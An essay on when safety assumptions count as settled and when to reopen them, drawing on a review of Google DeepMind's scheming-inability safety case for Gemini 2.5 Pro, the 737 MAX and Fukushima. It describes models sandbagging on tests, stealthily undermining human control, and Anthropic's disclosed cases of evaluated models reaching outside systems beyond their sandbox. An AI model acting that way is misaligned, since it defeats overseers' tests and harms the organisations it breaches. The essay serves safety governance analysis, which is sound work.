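Suppose the doubt is 0.001. A quiet year reduces it to about 0.0001 if q is 0.9, but only to 0.00095 if q is 0.05. If q is zero, the doubt stays at 0.001. Herd and Heinemann's rule does not include q, so an indicator that could never detect a violation would raise confidence just as fast as a good one.

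A team can estimate q by causing a violation itself. For example, a colleague could try to copy a dummy file as large as the model's weights while the security staff see whether the alarm goes off. Herd and Heinemann describe a related proposal by Daniel Ratiu and colleagues to add indicators that check the existing ones. For the effort assumption, developers can train a model to hold back on purpose and see whether their tests detect it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that learned to hold back by itself might do so differently.

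If q is close to zero or nobody can estimate it, the team should leave the indicator out of the record, since a run of normal readings would only reassure people. The team then has to rely on the end date and a new test of a different kind. If no such test exists, monitoring can't reduce the doubt, so the original evidence alone has to bring it within the limit.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

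In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on an inability argument about scheming. They argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. They then argue from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. An advantage of this approach is that they don't have to prove anything about the model's goals. The case covers use inside the company, and the researchers expected it to hold for the near future.

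Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published their external review of the case in April 2026. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't all notice the same things. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of searching for defeaters. They checked the logic step by step, weighed the evidence, looked for other ways the model could cause severe harm and built three arguments against the case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

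Their most basic criticisms concern scope. The top claim covers any severe harm, but the text deals with harm from scheming. The researchers hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might mean use by Google DeepMind or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

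It was also unclear which system the case was about. The reviewers modelled the system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers, but the company had tested only the language model at the centre. A model can learn from stored memories and instructions where it is running and what it may do, so the complete system could have more situational awareness than the model showed in its tests.

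The reviewers dispute that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide the fault. The example doesn't refute the argument by itself, since staff may check the work of a model they distrust more carefully than a routine update. But people who overlook an honest mistake would probably overlook the same mistake if a model made it on purpose.

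The reviewers concluded that the test results moderately support the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. They also found no evidence against the possibility that the model was holding back.

The period of validity was another weak point. The researchers extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but didn't tie this limit to anything measurable or list the events that would require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or a wider deployment. The reviewers consider this a serious omission because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the developer would spend those four months improving some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

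The reviewers applied the standard for a real release decision, which may be higher than the researchers were aiming for, and they describe the gaps as typical of the field. Google DeepMind may also have had relevant documents that it didn't publish, but those wouldn't help an outside reader who checks six months later whether the case still holds.

### An assumption that bridges the gap between tests

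The review mentions an assumption that covers the time between tests. It comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short document the company published about the model. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions, and sets alert thresholds well below them. Under this assumption, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a critical level, "models developed before the next regular testing interval will not reach that" level. The company calls this approximate continuity. It assumes that abilities grow slowly enough that the gap between the threshold and the critical level will last until the next test.

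The company used the assumption as a plain premise that spring. It ran the full set of tests on the March 2025 version. For the May version, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had reached an alert threshold in that field. It didn't repeat the tests on weapons, AI research or deceptive behaviour. This seems reasonable because the general results showed no sign of a large jump. The May version did better on some coding tests and slightly worse on several others.

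However, the card's general statement is that later models "will not" reach the level, but when the company applies it to the May version, it concludes only that this version was "unlikely" to. A 0.1 probability of reaching the level would be compatible with "unlikely" but far too high for "will not". The card doesn't give this probability or the length of the testing interval.

The same assumption appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for a model released that February. The model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently, but it stayed below the alert threshold because its results on the other tests were uneven. Apparently a particular skill can improve abruptly from one model to the next even if the overall result doesn't cross the threshold. This is some evidence against continuity, and an assessor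 should widen the uncertainty range to allow for it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026, still the latest the company listed in late July) sets out when the company retests a model. After further training, staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed and may run a lighter set of warning tests. The company requires another full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may also test more often when progress is fast.

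These rules would work as reopening conditions, and they address part of the reviewers' criticism, but they belong to the company's general framework, not to the safety case. The company itself still decides whether an increase in ability is large enough to matter. The governance section refers to responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" without naming a person or post. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

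The framework also lets the company change an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges the model to be far from the critical level. This affects how to record the assumption, because a higher threshold leaves a smaller buffer and so increases the doubt about continuity, even though the models haven't changed.

The company has also reclassified stealth and situational awareness. They had their own critical level in 2025 but now have a "tracked" level, which the company uses for risks that may arise below its critical levels. Because the company defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, the assumption as worded in 2025 no longer clearly covers the abilities the safety case was about, and a team that had recorded it would need to reword it.

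### The record filled in

The table shows an example of such an entry. All its figures and dates are made up except the $1 billion, which is the reviewers' lower limit for severe harm.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | No version of the model completed before the next full test on 1 July has enough stealth and situational awareness to seriously undermine human control |
| Decision | Whether to release an updated version on 1 May without testing it again. Gain if the assumption is true: $10 million. Loss if it is false: $1 billion. Cost of an early retest: $0.5 million |
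| Doubt and evidence | 0.002, based on the full test on 1 March, the distance from the warning level and the progress of earlier versions |
| Claims that depend on it | The updated version needs no extra safeguards against misalignment. Staff may use it to write monitoring software |
| Valid until | 1 July |
| Reopening conditions | A light test shows that the model has covered half the remaining distance to the warning level. The company raises that level. The model gets memory, new tools or access to more internal systems. A new use adds more to the possible loss than to the gain. The retest becomes cheaper |
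| Person responsible | A named member of the testing staff who doesn't report to the product team, and a named deputy |

The reopening condition about memory and tools follows from the review, because both can increase a model's situational awareness without changing the model. The entry on dependent claims also needs care, because the framework treats a model that reaches none of the company's levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. A false assumption here would therefore make several precautions seem unnecessary at once.

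With these figures, the threshold for release compared with holding back is

10/(10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0099.

The doubt of 0.002 is well below it. If there were no other option, the company could treat the assumption as settled and release the new version. But it can also run the retest early. Assuming that the retest makes no mistakes, the threshold for skipping it is

0.5/1,000 = 0.0005,

and the doubt is four times as large. Releasing without the retest gains an average of 0.998 × $10 million − 0.002 × $1 billion, or $7.98 million. Running the retest first gains 0.998 × $10 million − $0.5 million, or $9.48 million. The company should therefore run the retest, and until it has done so the assumption isn't settled for this decision.

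The $1 billion must be an average, since a model with these abilities might not use them to cause harm. The average would be $1 billion if, for example, one such model in ten caused $10 billion in damage and the other nine caused none. At a doubt of 0.002, the retest is worth its cost as long as the average loss is above $250 million.

It would be hard to show that the doubt is as low as 0.002. Even if no model had ever jumped from below the warning level to the level itself between two tests, the company would need about 1,500 such intervals to support that figure with 95% confidence. With 30 intervals, it could only put the rate below about 0.1. To justify a lower figure, it would have to understand how these abilities develop, and the sudden improvement on three of the tests suggests that nobody understands this very well yet.

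The decision doesn't require a precise estimate of the doubt. The retest is the best option whenever the doubt is between 0.0005 and 0.95, so an assessor who puts it at 0.002 and one who puts it at 0.1 can agree to run it. They would disagree only if no retest were available, because a doubt of 0.1 is about ten times too large for a release.

With the error rates of the imperfect test described earlier, the threshold rises to about 0.00125, and the retest is still worthwhile at a doubt of 0.002. At a catch rate of one half, it would barely be worthwhile. The rate might be that low if such models can recognise a test and hold back. But the same models could also have fooled the test on 1 March, in which case the doubt of 0.002 was too small to begin with, so a low catch rate wouldn't be a good reason to skip the retest.

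If the new version passes a retest that catches 80%, the doubt about it falls to about 0.0004, and the company can release it. For any version it trains in June, the company has to rely on continuity again, using the retest as the new starting point and adding a new entry to the record.

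## Settled assumptions that turned out false

The retest example used invented figures, but there are real cases in aviation, nuclear power and AI testing where people treated false assumptions as settled. Investigators or the companies themselves have published accounts of what happened.

### Pilots' reactions on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the aircraft's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail.

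On 29 October 2018, one such sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than its twin. The stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, act immediately to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure. It assumed the same for flight controls on all its models, in line with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing therefore classed unintended MCAS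 operation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", and designed the system to the requirements for that grade.

Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots faced a moving trim wheel, heavier controls and a falling nose. But the engineers didn't simulate the sensor failure, which sets off other warnings at the same time. On both accident flights the captain's control column shook, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

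Passing a simplified test like this is weak evidence that a crew could cope with all the alerts. If crews who could cope would pass 99% of the time and crews who couldn't would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a crew could cope by only 1.1.

There were earlier signs that the assumption was poorly supported, which is one of the six conditions for reopening. In 1996 an FAA team warned that secondary alerts can make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. In 2002 a joint FAA and industry study found that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators concluded that a series of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing the problem.

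On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely, and the captain reported the alerts to an engineer.

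After the first crash the FAA ordered a fuller description of the fault in the flight manual and told pilots to leave the motor switched off. This still relied on pilots to recognise the fault and carry out the procedure. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that turn off the motor and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash.

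Boeing then developed an MCAS update with additional layers of protection. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was that manufacturers of all large airliners should check their assumptions about pilots against every alert that might accompany a failure. Another was that the FAA should develop reliable methods for testing such assumptions.

### The height of a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

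A commission of Japan's parliament in 2012 and the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) examined how the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated the highest tsunami its plant might face. The original design allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society, and later to 6.1 metres.

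The original figure relied on a short historical record. Even a century without a larger wave would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 3%. Designers in the 1960s may have had little better evidence, but their successors did. In 2002 a government research body said that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant.

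The calculation was evidence that the assumption was false, and it didn't have to be conclusive. Suppose the managers thought it had only a one in ten chance of being right, and that a wave that high would come once in 500 years if it was. The yearly chance of a flood would then be one in 5,000, twice a limit of one in 10,000.

TEPCO asked the civil engineering society to study the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, which would take years, and kept using a lower figure in the meantime. Asking for a second opinion was reasonable, but TEPCO could have taken precautions while it waited, such as waterproofing the rooms that held the emergency generators. The IAEA criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures and the regulator for not demanding prompt action. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and knocked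 out most of its power, and three reactors melted down.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and since 2013 has required operators to bring existing plants up to new safety standards. Operators can therefore no longer keep an old assumption just because a plant was built under it.

### Isolation in AI evaluations

Developers test a model's ability to attack computer systems in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to real ones. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that this assumption had been false in some of its evaluations and that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

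A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the environments left an internet connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have revealed the problem.

Evidence against the assumption had been in the test records for months, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July about its own models and Hugging Face prompted a full search. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

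An open connection had also become more dangerous, because models could do more with it than before. Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional targets can look harmless, and that developers have to think about the risk differently as models become more capable. Checking the connection takes minutes, so even a small chance that it was open should have been enough reason to check, however reliable the partner was.

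The August post describes what Anthropic paused and what it had restarted by then:

| Activity | What Anthropic paused | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Briefly paused | Running again, with a program that blocks attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Paused for models not yet released | Resumed under new rules |
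| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Paused for several weeks on models not yet released | Most training resumed. Some environments remained paused until people had reviewed them, and others until a new version of the blocking program was ready |

Under the new rules, partners test without internet access by default. Before every evaluation, they verify the isolation and have the model, under close supervision, look for ways out of the environment. Testers therefore no longer carry the assumption of isolation over from one evaluation to the next.

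Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in the model's instructions, instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the statement is false, but the instruction still applies.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, that the first review had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from other kinds of test. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four. These are the company's own findings, though it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation.

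The restart didn't last everywhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports less serious cases outside the cyber evaluations, some involving government websites. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company has now restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This is a better condition for resuming than a fixed date, provided that someone has written down what evidence would show the safeguards are reliable.

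### Wrongly settled, reopened too late or never stated

An assumption can fail because people settled it on poor evidence, because they had good grounds at first but ignored later changes, or because they never stated it. Each case involves all three problems to different degrees.

| Case | Poor grounds at the start? | Reopened too late? | Unstated assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes, the simulator tests left out the other alerts | Yes, the changes after the first crash still relied on the pilots | Pilots who cope with one symptom will cope with it among several others |
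| Fukushima | Debatable by the standards of the 1960s | Yes, nearly three years passed after the 15.7-metre estimate | No large tsunami will come while the experts deliberate |
| Test isolation | Yes, it depended on one layer that nobody had adequately checked | Yes, the evidence was in the records from January | Both companies have the same understanding of how the environment is connected |

Boeing's main mistake was settling the assumption on the wrong test. A reviewer could have caught this before the first passenger flight by asking what else happens in the cockpit when a sensor fails. A rule for reopening the assumption would have applied only after the aircraft was in service.

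At Fukushima the main fault was delay. TEPCO had the new tsunami estimate and the right people had seen it, so searching harder for evidence wouldn't have helped. It needed a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do while an estimate was in dispute.

The isolation case is harder to classify. The testers stated the assumption when they instructed the models that they had no internet access, but that statement relied on an understanding between two companies that nobody seems to have written down. Assumptions are especially likely to go unnoticed when work passes from one organisation to another, because each can check its own part without seeing what neither has checked.

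### Pressure against reopening

The Japanese parliament's commission found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they might interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. A company that reopens an assumption creates a written record of its doubts, and if an accident follows, that record will look worse in court than no record at all. A regulator can reduce companies' reluctance to reopen assumptions by punishing them for failing to record doubts, but not for recording them.

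Managers also have little personal reason to reopen an assumption about a rare disaster. With the figures above, a manager who expects to stay for three years has about a 0.06% chance of being there when the wave comes, but if she pays for a seawall, the cost appears in this year's budget. She can sincerely think that the matter needs more study.

Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which its models learn, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

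In April, before it knew about the isolation failures, the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those in use for problems and returned them to use only after repairs. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. The freeze shows that a company can make time for such checks if its leaders decide to. These checks missed the isolation failures because they covered training and not evaluations by outside partners.

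Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that stops work while its rivals continue may lose ground. Anthropic says it can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that slowing the whole field requires coordination between companies and governments. This is a fair point about long pauses, but it doesn't justify skipping a check that takes an afternoon.

The NTSB's report shows how an assumption can persist even without commercial pressure, which the report doesn't discuss in Boeing's case. The guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, but it didn't include clear instructions on how to account for multiple alerts. Engineers who followed it had no obvious occasion to ask whether the assumption still made sense.

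### Judging the decision, not the outcome

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami was close to the actual height of 14 to 15 metres, but partly by luck, because the engineers had assumed a different and smaller earthquake than the one that struck. In 2008 the estimate was one of several, and experts disagreed about the theory behind it.

Japanese judges have disagreed too. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, because it didn't think they could have foreseen such a tsunami. In 2022 the same court held former executives liable in a civil case, and a higher court overturned that judgment in 2025. These rulings don't settle whether TEPCO should have acted, because a doubt can justify installing waterproof doors even if it is too small to justify a conviction.

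People may have been right to settle an assumption that turned out false. If a company settles 10,000 assumptions, each with a correctly estimated 0.0001 probability of being false, it should expect one to be false. A reviewer has to judge the decision by the evidence, stakes and checks they had at the time. She can make this easier by giving the file to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome and asking what he would have done.

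The criticism of Boeing's test still holds after this exercise, since engineers could have predicted which alerts a failed sensor would trigger. The criticism of Anthropic for not checking the connection also holds, because the check would have taken little effort and the company knew that its models were running without their usual safeguards. The older signs in aviation are less damning, since a general warning from 2002 about human error applied to every airliner and didn't point to MCAS.

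### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

All three cases are here because the assumption failed, so they can't show how often settled assumptions fail. To estimate that, one would need to know how many assumptions people settled in the same period and how many were false, including the false ones that did no harm.

False assumptions are hardest to find when they cause no harm. Anthropic found various configuration errors in its own test environments that its models had used, but none that led to a breach of outside systems. Few people would have looked for these errors without the July incidents. Likewise, the operator of Tokai Daini, another nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new local estimate of tsunami heights. The plant kept enough emergency power in 2011 to cool its reactor, and far fewer people have heard of it than of Fukushima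 Daiichi.

Anthropic's July disclosure counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a model reached somebody's systems. Even a search that large doesn't show how often the connection was open, because it may have been open in many other runs without any consequence. Companies that haven't searched their records will report no failures, which makes the careful ones look worse.

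Studying only failures can also make warnings look more reliable than they are. A warning preceded the failure in all three cases, but these cases don't show how often true assumptions have warnings too. Suppose a company has settled 1,000 assumptions, ten of which are false, and that all ten false ones and 300 of the 990 true ones had a warning. Then only 10 of the 310 warnings, or about 3%, concerned a false assumption. A reviewer who dismissed every warning would usually be right, but a 3% chance that an assumption is false is far above the limits calculated earlier for a dangerous release, so she should still reopen the assumption.

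A company that kept a record of every settled assumption could estimate how often they are false by thoroughly checking a random sample, whether or not anything had gone wrong. If it checked 300 and found none false, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all its settled assumptions were false. That limit is a hundred times too high to justify putting the probability that any one of them is false at 0.0001, but the sample would be better evidence than a collection of famous accidents.
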